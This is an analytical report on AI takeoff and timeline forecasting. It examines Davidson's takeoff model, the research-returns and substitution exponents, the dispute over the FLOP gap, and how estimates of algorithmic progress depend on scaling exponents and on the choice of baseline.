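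Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for this number is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2, and he guesses that two more improvements of that size might take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them, which suggests a gap of about five OOMs. A comparison with human brains suggests a smaller gap. A brain 10% larger is associated with about five more IQ points, so a brain ten times larger would, "extrapolating heroically", add about 120, which seems enough to go from 20% of tasks to all of them. Davidson assumes that a model ten times larger needs a hundred times the training compute, so this argument gives a gap of two OOMs.

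That last step uses the data exponent. A hundredfold increase in compute for a tenfold larger model implies an exponent of 1, the Chinchilla value. Cotra's 0.8 would give 1.8 OOMs instead of 2, and Kaplan's 0.37 would give 1.4 (own arithmetic). The difference is much smaller than the disagreement between the two kinds of evidence. Horizon length could matter far more. If AI can learn 20% of tasks from examples that last seconds but needs examples that last months for the rest, the gap is more than five OOMs.

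Davidson reached his three-year median in stages. He first divided the gap by the growth rate, which gave eight years. His full model adds bottlenecks, and without AI help it gave 12 years in his summary and 14 in a table in the longer report. Letting AI do research cut this to five. He then ran the model 10,000 times with inputs drawn from ranges, which gave a median of 2.9 years, a 10th percentile of 0.8 and a 90th of 12.5. The median fell partly because a low compute requirement rules out a wide gap, so the typical gap in these runs was 3.3 orders of magnitude.

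Across the five scenarios in *Takeoff speeds report*, AI's help with research and the wider economy shortens takeoff by a factor of 1.7 to 4.5 (own arithmetic). The size of this effect depends on the exponents that determine how much research improves software and chips.

### Where the returns to research come from

Davidson uses a standard model from growth economics. Let A be the efficiency of software or hardware and I the research input in a given year. Then

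yearly gain in A ∝ I^λ × A^φ

If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the year's progress. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more work than the last. Adding up the gains over time gives

A ∝ R^r, with r = 1/(1 − φ)

where R is the running total of I^λ. The size of r shows how quickly research gets harder. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, which is 15% more at r = 5 and 74% more at r = 1.25 (own arithmetic). For research across the whole economy, Davidson takes a value of one third from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, an influential economics paper by Bloom and colleagues. At that value, each doubling takes eight times as much research as the last.

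He estimates r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research. For hardware, he measures research input as spending on semiconductor research, using data from Bloom and colleagues that he extended past 2015 and adjusted for inflation.

| Period | Growth of FLOP per dollar, per year | Growth of cumulative research, per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
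| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, graphics chips only | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

The first three rows use just three values for FLOP per dollar, from 1970, 2008 and 2018, which Davidson read from an appendix to Cotra's report. The fourth, which he chose as his estimate of the current value, uses Epoch's data on graphics chips. So the table's four estimates of r rest on only one spending series and two chip-price series. The estimates also depend on what counts as relevant research. Davidson notes that he could have included all of computing and electronics, or counted only the design of chips for AI, and that either choice might change the growth rate and therefore r.

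The software estimate rests on less evidence. For efficiency, he used OpenAI's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, which is efficiency growth of 52% a year. For research input, he used Besiroglu's dissertation, which counted researchers publishing in three fields and adjusted for their salaries. Input grew by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs.

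Dividing 52% by computer vision's 20% growth rate gives an r of about 2.5. The other two growth rates would give 1.4 and 1.2 (own arithmetic), but computer vision is the natural match for an image benchmark. Davidson thought all three rates were probably too high. He also pointed out that if research grew more slowly before 2012, the cumulative total grew more slowly than the yearly figures suggest. Both corrections would raise r.

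Davidson lowered the figure to 1.25 anyway. Cotra had argued that researchers get quick, clear feedback on an image benchmark and would make slower progress on something nobody had built before, such as a transformative model. She therefore assumed about half the measured rate of progress, and Davidson did the same. He also suspected that people measure progress mainly in areas where it is fast. In the other direction, he mentioned that some algorithmic improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. These considerations are reasonable, but none of them yields a factor of two, which alone moves the arrival date by about three years.

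### What changes at r = 1

Suppose AI systems do all software research and the stock of chips is fixed. Research input is then proportional to software efficiency, because doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers.

If 1,000 AI researchers take a year to double the cumulative total of research, software becomes 2^r times as efficient and the number of researchers rises to 1,000 × 2^r. The next doubling takes twice as much work, so they finish it in 2/2^r, or 2^(1−r), years. If r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last. *Takeoff speeds report* calls this a software singularity, because the equations reach infinite efficiency in a finite time. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, which the report calls a fizzle.

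The table below shows how much difference r makes over ten doublings of cumulative research. Time is measured in multiples of the first doubling's duration, and all figures were calculated for this report.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for ten doublings | Improvement in software, OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 3.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
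| 1.25 | 0.84 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 2.5 | 0.35 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

At r = 1.2, software improves more than ten times as much as at r = 0.8, in less than a third of the time. Both values lie within the range Davidson uses in his simulations, where half of the draws for r fall between 0.8 and 1.25 and half between 1.25 and 5, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each interval. So r has about a 25% chance of starting below 1 (own arithmetic).

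Davidson's model also lowers r by a fixed amount with each OOM of progress, until r reaches zero at the physical limit of efficiency, where further research achieves nothing. Starting from 1.25, r drops below 1 a fifth of the way to that limit, which would be after two OOMs if software could improve by ten in total (own arithmetic). Human researchers might make much of that progress before AI can take over their work. Davidson still thinks a software singularity is more likely than not, but the margin is small at his central estimate.

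The threshold is harder to cross while people still do some of the research. If the number of people and chips is fixed and AI does a fraction f of the tasks, research input grows only as efficiency^f, so the condition becomes r × f > 1. AI must then do more than 80% of research tasks if r = 1.25, and more than 40% if r = 2.5 (own arithmetic). Progress can speed up before that point because f is rising and developers are adding people and chips, but software can't yet keep accelerating by itself.

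*Takeoff speeds report* gives a similar condition for hardware. Laboratory equipment accounts for about 30% of the work in chip research, and AI can't replace it, so r × 0.7 must exceed 1. At r = 5 the product is 3.5, well above the threshold, but the threshold matters less in practice for hardware because better chip designs have no effect until a factory has made the chips.

Davidson makes a rough calculation of how long the first doubling of efficiency would take once AI can do all of the research. He starts with 20,000 good software researchers who double efficiency every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years of work. He assumes each doubling will by then take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. If training that AI takes 10^32 FLOP over four months, a tenth of the same chips could run about 100 million AI researchers. They would finish the doubling in about two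 weeks (own arithmetic), which Davidson rounds up to a month.

With a first doubling of two weeks, ten doublings would take about three months at r = 1.2 and about nine months at r = 0.8. Even the slower case would be extremely fast by present standards. In Davidson's simulations, software almost always doubles in less than six months by the time AI can do everything, whether or not r is above 1. Whether r exceeds 1 therefore matters most for how much software can improve without more chips. How abruptly progress speeds up when AI takes over depends more on whether 100 million AI researchers can do 100 million researchers' worth of work.

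### Crowded research and missing inputs

The exponent λ describes crowding. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, and some steps have to wait for others. Davidson's best guess for λ is roughly two thirds. At that value, 100 times as many researchers make progress about 22 times as fast, compared with 10 times as fast at λ = 0.5 (own arithmetic).

The historical data can only determine the product of λ and r, because when research input grows steadily, efficiency grows λ × r times as fast. If λ is lower, the estimate of r must be higher by the same factor. The threshold for a software singularity becomes λ × r > 1, so a different λ doesn't change whether the estimates meet it. Davidson concludes that crowding makes no difference to a forecast in which input keeps growing steadily.

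Two forecasters could agree that λ × r is 1.25, and therefore agree about the past, but still differ greatly about what happens when AI multiplies research effort a hundredfold within a year. The one with the higher λ expects a much larger jump. This is probably why λ strongly affects takeoff in the model but doesn't affect the fit to historical trends. AI that thinks faster would avoid some of the penalty from adding researchers, since one researcher working for 1,000 subjective years doesn't duplicate anyone's work. At λ = 2/3, a thousandfold increase in thinking speed is worth ten times as much as a thousandfold increase in numbers.

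The third exponent, ρ, concerns the tasks that AI hasn't taken over. Economists use it to measure how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. At ρ = 1 the tasks are perfect substitutes, and at ρ = 0 the model reduces to the earlier formula for research input. When ρ is negative, the scarcest task limits how much the others can contribute. Davidson uses −0.5, based on economic evidence that he describes as only weakly relevant.

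If AI automates a fraction x of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so output rises by a factor of at least 1/(1 − x). With unlimited AI work on the automated tasks, the increase is

1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

At ρ = −0.5, the exponent in this formula is 3. Automating half of all tasks then raises output by between 2 and 8 times, and automating three quarters raises it by between 4 and 64 times. At ρ = −1.25, the exponent falls to 1.8, and the upper limits fall to 3.5 and 12 times (own arithmetic). The formula applies to research as well as to the economy. ρ matters more as AI comes closer to doing every task, but nobody has observed an economy or a research field in that state.

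Even after AI can do all the thinking, machinery remains scarce in both the economy and chip research. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI workers without any more machinery would raise economic output about sixfold and speed up chip research about a hundredfold.

For software, the scarce input is compute for experiments. Efficient algorithms let more AI researchers run on the same chips, but they don't directly produce more chips to experiment on. If experiments account for 30% of the research process and ρ is 0, then by analogy with hardware, r must exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.43, for software to keep accelerating by itself, so Davidson's value of 1.25 isn't enough (own arithmetic).

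A negative ρ has a stronger effect, because it puts a ceiling on research speed. If ρ is −0.5 and experiments are 30% of the process, unlimited AI researchers can raise research input by a factor of at most 11, or 100 if experiments are 10% (own arithmetic). Once research is near its ceiling, each doubling of the cumulative total takes longer than the last, even if r is 5. To predict whether software research would keep accelerating, a forecaster therefore needs to know both r and whether AI work can substitute for experiments. The dividing line is ρ = 0, above which enough AI work can replace any amount of experimentation.

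| Exponent | Davidson's estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to hardware research, r | About 5 | One spending series, two series on FLOP per dollar |
| Returns to software research, r | 1.25 | One efficiency trend, author counts in three fields, then halved |
| Parallel research, λ | About 2/3 | Judgement |
| Substitution between tasks, ρ | −0.5 | Economic evidence from other settings |

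### Inputs that move the date and inputs that move takeoff

Davidson varied each input from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others fixed. Takeoff speed depended most on the compute needed for full automation, followed by the FLOP gap, the penalty for parallel research, and the returns to software research. Next came how much easier it is to automate research than other work, then the bottleneck exponent ρ, and finally how far developers can make up for a smaller training run by letting AI think for longer. This ranking does not include the returns to hardware research, the best measured of the four exponents.

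This ranking reflects both how strongly the model responds to an input and how uncertain Davidson is about it. The software returns exponent ranks higher partly because its range is wide, from 0.8 to 5. A better measurement could lower its rank without any change to the model.

The inputs affect arrival dates somewhat differently. The next table gives results from Davidson's two documents, where the arrival date is the date of full automation.

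| Change | Arrival | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Median compute requirement lowered from 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP | 2043 to 2034 | 2.9 to 1.7 years |
| Software r raised from 1.25 to 2.5 | About 3 years earlier | Faster |
| AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer | About 5 years earlier | – |
| Wider FLOP gap, same requirement for full automation | Earlier | Slower |

Only the FLOP gap moves the two results in opposite directions. A wider gap means AI can do 20% of tasks with less compute, so it starts to help with research sooner. Takeoff then starts and ends earlier, but lasts longer. The other changes bring full automation forward and, where Davidson reports the effect on takeoff, make takeoff faster.

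Lowering the requirement by five OOMs brings the median date forward by almost ten years, or about two years per OOM (own arithmetic). Davidson's best-guess runs show a similar pattern. They reach full automation in 2038 if the requirement is 10^33 FLOP, in 2044 at 10^36 and in 2050 at 10^39. The biological anchors framework gives 2043, 2050 and 2062 for the same requirements. Between 10^36 and 10^39 FLOP, each OOM adds about four years to the biological anchors forecast and two to Davidson's. However, Davidson also widened the FLOP gap as the requirement rose, which makes his dates for the higher requirements earlier than they would otherwise be.

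The feedback loop therefore makes the date less sensitive to the exponents behind the compute requirement. Moving Cotra's data exponent from 0.8 to 1 adds about half an OOM to the requirement for a brain-sized network, which delays Davidson's forecast by about a year. Correcting the amount of data as well brings the total increase to 2.6 OOMs and the delay to about five years. In Cotra's model, the same correction adds about 7 to 11 years (own arithmetic).

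The research exponents partly play that role instead. Doubling the returns to software research has the same effect on the date as lowering the compute requirement by about 1.5 OOMs (own arithmetic). One forecaster who commented on the report entered a requirement of 3 × 10^29 FLOP, a software r of 2.5 and a FLOP gap of two OOMs, and the model's date for explosive growth was mid-2028. That is about 16 years earlier than Davidson's best guess of 2044. The lower requirement would account for about 13 of those years and the higher r for the other three (own arithmetic). The choice of r matters a good deal, but most of the disagreement is still about the compute requirement.

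### The dispute over the FLOP gap

The FLOP gap also has an effect that Davidson probably didn't intend. A critic who examined the model's code raised the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and left the requirement for 20% automation at 10^32. The model then reached 6% automation, the point at which investors start spending much more on AI, about two and a half years sooner, even though making the hardest tasks harder should have no effect on the easiest ones.

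This happens because the user supplies only the requirement for full automation and the gap, and the code calculates the other levels from them. On a logarithmic scale, the code divides the gap into seven equal units. It places the requirement for 20% automation seven units below the requirement for full automation, and the requirement for 5% nine and a half units below. Widening the gap from four OOMs to seven makes each unit larger, so the requirement for 5% automation falls from about 10^30.6 to 10^29.5 FLOP, roughly a twelfth of its former value (own arithmetic).

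The critic rewrote the code so that the requirements below 20% no longer depended on the gap. With the harder final tasks, takeoff then lasted 11 years instead of 8.6. Commenting on the critique, Davidson partly answered it by arguing that if tasks are bunched together above 20%, they are probably bunched together below it too, so the two parts of the curve should be related. The critic accepted that breaking this link entirely is a drawback of the rewritten version.

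*Takeoff speeds report* defends the shape of the curve mainly on practical grounds. The model makes the distance from 1% to 20% automation half as long as the distance from 20% to 100%, although Davidson's best guess is that the first is at least as long as the second. He shortened the first distance because a longer one would sometimes imply that AI could already do well over 1% of tasks. That much automation would have been worth more than $500 billion a year, but AI revenues at the time were at most about $100 billion. When the critic made the two distances roughly equal, to match Davidson's stated view, full automation came a little over two years sooner. Changing this assumption about the easy end of the curve, which Davidson made partly for convenience, moves the date almost as much as doubling the returns to software research.

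The critic also objected to the general claim that, when the compute requirement is fixed, slower takeoff means earlier full automation. The claim holds if a forecaster widens the gap and changes nothing else. But whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate may also make AI a poor substitute for people in research. When the critic widened the gap to seven orders of magnitude, lowered ρ from −0.5 to −1.25 and removed the option of letting AI think for longer, takeoff slowed and full automation came later.

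## Does the estimated rate of algorithmic progress depend on exponents too?

The rate of algorithmic progress is probably the input that Cotra got most wrong, and it depends on scaling exponents. Researchers measure it by comparing how loss falls with compute under an old training method and a new one. When the two methods have different exponents, the gain from the new one grows with the size of the training run, so no single yearly rate describes progress at every scale. Published estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

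### How Cotra chose her rate

Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They retrained open-source networks on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, until each matched the score that AlexNet reached in 2012, and recorded the compute this took. EfficientNet-B0, from 2019, needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Their trend line, which runs through only six networks, gives the 16-month halving time that Davidson also used. At that rate, efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year, the same as Davidson's 52% with continuous compounding (own arithmetic).

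Cotra had a little other evidence. Hernandez and Brown also reported that the solving time of commercial optimisation software on fixed hardware had halved about every 13 months over 21 years. Another researcher told her that Grace's older survey of six fields was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. She chose not to examine that survey in detail because most of it predated modern neural networks.

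She then slowed the rate to a halving every two to three years, or about 1.3-fold growth a year. She expected slower progress on a transformative model than on an image benchmark, partly because such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She thought some readers would raise the rate instead. She wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends", in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten. She had given this input less thought than any other main part of her model.

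Using AlexNet's score as the target probably made algorithmic progress look slow. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, by Epoch AI, explains that even an old network can reach an easy target without much extra compute, so better algorithms seem to matter little. They seem to explain almost everything when the target is hard, because an old network might need an enormous amount of compute to reach it. Hernandez and Brown's estimate is about 0.23 OOMs a year (own arithmetic), while Erdil and Besiroglu's later estimate for computer vision, which Epoch AI uses in its interactive model, is 0.4.

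### What Crox found

In 2025, John Crox compared the growth of effective compute in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's later measurements. Effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year in the model, but the measured rate was about 12-fold, because physical training compute was growing four- or fivefold a year and algorithms were improving threefold.

Astral Codex Ten's version of the comparison gives 3.6 and 10.7 instead. The two measured figures are close, and both include threefold algorithmic progress, but the blog gets 3.6-fold growth in physical compute by multiplying the trends in spending, chip prices and training-run length.

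The assumed figures are harder to reconcile. Crox's 2.5 matches the sum of Cotra's long-run trends, which is 0.39 orders of magnitude a year. The blog's 3.6 may apply only to the early years of her forecast, or it may be a mistake, since the blog gives the same number for the measured growth of physical compute.

The discrepancy affects how much of the error to attribute to algorithmic progress. Raising that progress from 1.3-fold to threefold a year adds 0.36 orders of magnitude a year. That is about three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7, but only a little over half the gap between 2.5 and 12 (own arithmetic). On Crox's own figures, developers' faster growth in physical compute mattered nearly as much.

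According to the blog, Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 when Crox runs it with Epoch's numbers, but Crox changed the compute requirement as well as the growth rates. Faster growth alone moved full automation from 2040, the interactive model's original date, to late 2034. Lowering the compute requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP alone gave 2032, and the two changes together gave late 2028. Crox then built three scenarios by hand, with dates from 2026 to 2035 and a mean of 2030. Growth slows in all but the fastest scenario.

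The lower requirement comes from Crox's guess that the best models of late 2024, which he put at around 10^27 effective FLOP, could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He extrapolated from this using Davidson's assumption that going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude. The guess moved the date by eight years, more than the five or six years from the growth rates, which are much better measured.

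Crox also had to choose an exponent to enter a threefold rate, because Davidson's model calculates software progress from research input and the returns exponent r. He kept r at 1.25 and set research input to grow 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. If he had kept input growth near 20% a year, he would have needed an r of about 6 (own arithmetic). Both choices reproduce the measured rate, but at r = 6 software improves far faster once AI systems take over the research.

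### An efficiency gain is a distance between two curves

A researcher can plot loss against training compute on logarithmic axes, with one line for an old training method and one for a new one. At any given loss, the horizontal distance between the lines shows how much less compute the new method needs. If the lines are parallel, that distance is the same everywhere, and small training runs are enough to measure it. If the new line is steeper, the distance widens as compute grows.

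Suppose that reducible loss follows A·C^(−γ) for each method, with its own A and γ. Setting the two losses equal gives

efficiency gain ∝ C^(γ_new/γ_old − 1)

where C is the compute used with the new method. Equal exponents make the power zero, so the gain is constant. If γ is 10% higher for the new method, the gain grows as C^0.1. A developer whose compute grows fivefold a year would then measure 17% algorithmic progress every year, even if nobody invented anything after the first improvement (own arithmetic).

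Most estimates assume that the lines are parallel. In the best-known one, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues started from the Hoffmann loss equation and replaced the number of parameters and the amount of data with "effective" versions that grow exponentially with publication date. A newer model then behaves like a larger old model trained on more text, and the benefit is the same at every scale. Using hundreds of language models published from 2012 to 2023, they found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year.

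An estimate like this needs a loss exponent to convert better performance into compute saved. Suppose newer methods cut reducible loss by 16% a year at fixed compute. At DeepMind's γ of 0.154, the older method would need 3.1 times as much compute to catch up, and at the replication's 0.178 it would need 2.7 times as much. A higher γ lowers the Direct Approach's compute requirement, but it also lowers the measured rate of progress towards it. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year at the higher rate of progress, the lower rate would add about half a year to the time needed to cover eight orders of magnitude (own arithmetic). This is only an illustration, since Ho and his colleagues fitted their exponents to their own data.

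Their model also assumes that every developer has equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill has pointed out that this biases the estimate, because the developers with the most compute may also have the best methods. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than his own paper's estimate.

### Transformers against LSTMs

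Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested whether the lines are parallel by comparing Transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, both on web text. To separate the original Transformer from later refinements, they also trained a "retro" version with four of them undone.

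| Network | Compute exponent γ |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Retro Transformer | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |

With these exponents, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4 (own arithmetic). The measured advantage was 7.9-fold at a reducible loss of 3.4 and 29-fold at 2.5. Extrapolation to 2017 compute levels, when the Transformer appeared, gives an advantage of about 77-fold.

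Gundlach and colleagues treat the slopes of the modern and retro Transformers, 0.093 and 0.089, as practically the same. That is reasonable over the range they measured, but the difference is enough to nearly double the modern version's advantage between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP (own arithmetic).

The later refinements did little at small scale. The team undid them one at a time in a model with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Multiplying the separate gains implies a 3.55-fold reduction in compute, but all four refinements together gave only a 1.33-fold reduction. A forecaster who multiplies the improvements claimed in separate papers would therefore overestimate progress.

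The gain from replacing Kaplan's split between model size and data with DeepMind's also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues used the Hoffmann equation with its original rounded constants to estimate a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 compute. The replication's constants give 2.3-fold at the same compute, and at 10^26 FLOP they reduce the gain from about 130-fold to about 39-fold (own arithmetic). The fitting error in the Chinchilla paper therefore causes an error in this estimate of algorithmic progress.

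The paper's total gain from 2012 to 2023 is 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers trained with Kaplan's split contributes 352-fold, the better split 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10^16 FLOP, the same improvements give only about a 20-fold gain.

### What a 25% error in the exponents does

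Gundlach and colleagues fitted their lines to training runs from about 10^16 FLOP upwards and extended them to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Because all of these results depend on that long extrapolation, they varied the difference between the Transformer and LSTM exponents by 25% in each direction and recalculated the total gain.

| How the line turns | Total gain, 2012–2023 | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Published exponents | 3,360 | 2.1 |
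| About the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP | 485 to 35,860 | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| With the coefficient held fixed | 17 to 2.16 million | 1.3 to 3.8 |

*The yearly ranges are own arithmetic, over eleven years.*

The pivot rule applies here too. Holding the coefficient fixed makes the line pivot at a training run of one FLOP, which widens the range from 1.9 orders of magnitude to 5.1 (own arithmetic). The narrower range is more sensible because it keeps the loss the team measured. Even so, changing an exponent by 0.0065 moves the estimate of past progress by about an order of magnitude.

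The paper's own revisions show this sensitivity. An earlier version put the total above 20,000-fold, very close to the 22,000-fold in Ho's study. Epoch AI and Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* both discuss the earlier version's figure, which was for about 10^23 FLOP. The difference in compute accounts for roughly 0.3 of the 0.8 orders of magnitude between the two versions (own arithmetic), and changes to the fits presumably account for the rest.

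The 95% confidence intervals extend at most 0.001 either side of the estimated exponents, but they don't account for the main sources of possible error. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs, so better settings might make the LSTM line steeper. The final experiments were also small, taking three days in total on eight GPUs, and a difference in slope at 10^17 FLOP may not persist at 10^22.

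Exponents also vary more between datasets than between these two kinds of network. The modern Transformer's γ of 0.093 is within the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Porian and colleagues found, but Hoffmann's was 0.154, with different text and a different tokenizer. This variation may not matter much for the ratio between two methods trained on the same text. But it would greatly affect the Direct Approach, because the required cut in reducible loss takes about 11 OOMs of compute at 0.154 and about 19 at 0.093 (own arithmetic).

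### Progress relative to what?

If gains depend on scale, the yearly rate depends on which old method a researcher compares against. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains ever larger Transformers of one fixed design, a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The developer's efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, because they treat the mixture of experts as giving the same twofold gain at every scale.

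The choice of baseline matters for a forecast because Cotra stated her compute requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms, and developers were already using Transformers by then. Gains from replacing LSTMs with Transformers therefore don't reduce the compute still required. Excluding that switch, the paper's reconstruction gives a gain of about 9.6-fold at 2023 compute levels. Spread over the six years from 2017, that is less than 1.5-fold a year, not far above Cotra's 1.3 (own arithmetic).

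The reconstruction suggests that the threefold rate is the wrong number to compare with hers, because that rate partly measures the growing advantage of Transformers over networks that nobody at the frontier still used. But the reconstruction isn't enough to conclude that she was nearly right, because it leaves out better training data and everything developers do after the initial training on text, such as reinforcement learning.

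Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, worked out what the paper's first version implied for a developer whose compute never grows. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months, and most of that gain would have come from the one-off switch to Transformers. With compute growing as it did historically, efficiency would have risen 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months.

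The note also argues that the paper understates how much depends on scale. Two other studies found that the gain from a mixture of experts grows with compute, but they disagree on the exponent. One estimated a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise the 3,360-fold total to nearly 12,000-fold (own arithmetic).

Gains can also shrink with scale. Forethought cites the paper *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which reports that removing low-quality text helps small training runs but hurts when there is enough compute. A forecaster who measured that method at small scale and assumed it helped equally at every scale would count a gain that disappears at the frontier.

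Existing estimates of r, the returns to research, attribute software progress to research effort or to a mix of research and experiments. If larger training runs produced much of that progress, researchers contributed less and the estimates are too high. Software progress faster than the threefold a year they are based on would have the opposite effect. A tenfold yearly rate would roughly double r for the same growth in research effort (own arithmetic). After weighing both corrections, Epoch AI's Ho thought it less likely than before that software progress would keep accelerating by itself.

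### How fast is progress now?

Several newer estimates are much higher than threefold. In 2025, Ho and other colleagues estimated about sixfold a year, with a 95% interval of 2 to 50 across different model families. A simpler statistical method on similar data gave 20-fold. Ho's personal guess, which includes post-training, is tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For each of several scores on a combined index of benchmarks, he found the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to show how quickly the compute fell. The median line gave 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his own judgement gave 60-fold. His forecast for the following year was 20-fold,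 with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

This method avoids assuming a loss equation, but each line has only a few points, so the estimate can be far off. In an example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that implies algorithmic progress of 5^12 times a year, or more than 200 million.

Catch-up progress may also overstate the rate of progress relevant to a timeline forecast. It measures the fall in compute needed to repeat what another developer has already done. One way to repeat it is to train a small model on the output of a larger one, known as distillation, and the compute count usually leaves out the larger model's compute. But a developer trying to build the first transformative system would have no better model to copy.

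Experiments at fixed, small scale give much lower numbers. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, Patel and Han combined a training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on up to 10^19 FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better recipes gave a 1.24-fold gain a year, better data 1.51-fold, and the two together 1.57-fold. Over six years, the combined gain comes to about 15-fold, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold (own arithmetic).

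Patel and Han warn that their runs were too small to capture gains that appear only at scale. They also left out synthetic data, reinforcement learning, and benchmarks for difficult tasks such as programming. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from text of mixed quality. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimates a similar rate of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held fixed.

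Other estimates are close to the original threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a threefold estimate that Gundlach and others derived from falling prices. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the original estimate came from a regression on published losses, so the three don't measure quite the same thing.

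Much of the range probably reflects different quantities rather than uncertainty about a single number. The low estimates are for small, fixed compute, the middle ones are for developers whose compute is growing, and the highest ones are for imitators. Epoch AI thinks that better data and dependence on scale both play an important part, but is not sure that either is enough to explain the fast rates. Capabilities kept improving in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which favours data as the explanation.

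### Years to cross eight orders of magnitude

GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train, and Cotra's median estimate for a short-horizon, brain-sized network was about 10^31. The next table shows how long it takes to cross those eight orders of magnitude at each of the growth rates in Crox's comparison. It also shows the delay from raising Cotra's data exponent to 1, and the delay from also correcting the amount of data. The two changes together add 2.6 orders of magnitude.

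| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years for eight OOMs | Extra years, exponent only | Extra years, exponent and data level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 20.1 | 1.3 | 6.5 |
| 3.6-fold | 14.4 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| 10.7-fold | 7.8 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

*Own arithmetic.*

Replacing the assumed growth rate with the measured one moves the forecast 12 years earlier if Cotra's rate was 2.5-fold and nearly 7 years earlier if it was 3.6-fold. Both shifts are at least seven times as large as the delay from the higher exponent. The full Chinchilla correction causes a delay closer in size to these shifts, but faster growth shortens that delay too.

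The choice among current estimates of algorithmic progress matters less while developers keep buying much more compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that AI chips' performance per dollar has improved 1.49-fold a year since 2023. If spending stopped rising, training compute would grow only about as fast as performance per dollar.

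| Estimate | Algorithmic gain per year | Years for eight OOMs if compute grows 5-fold | Years if compute grows 1.49-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Podcast, small fixed scale | 1.57 | 8.9 | 22 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7 | 8.6 | 20 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, compared with LSTMs | 2.1 | 7.8 | 16 |
| Ho and colleagues, regression on published models | 3 | 6.8 | 12 |
| Ho and colleagues in 2025, main method | 6 | 5.4 | 8 |
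| MIRI, catch-up, median line | 16 | 4.2 | 6 |
| MIRI, catch-up, weighted average | 60 | 3.2 | 4 |

*The last two columns are own arithmetic.*

The lowest and highest estimates are less than six years apart when compute grows fivefold, but about 18 years apart when it grows 1.49-fold, because algorithms then have to supply most of the growth. This uncertainty therefore matters most for forecasts with dates after spending reaches its cap.

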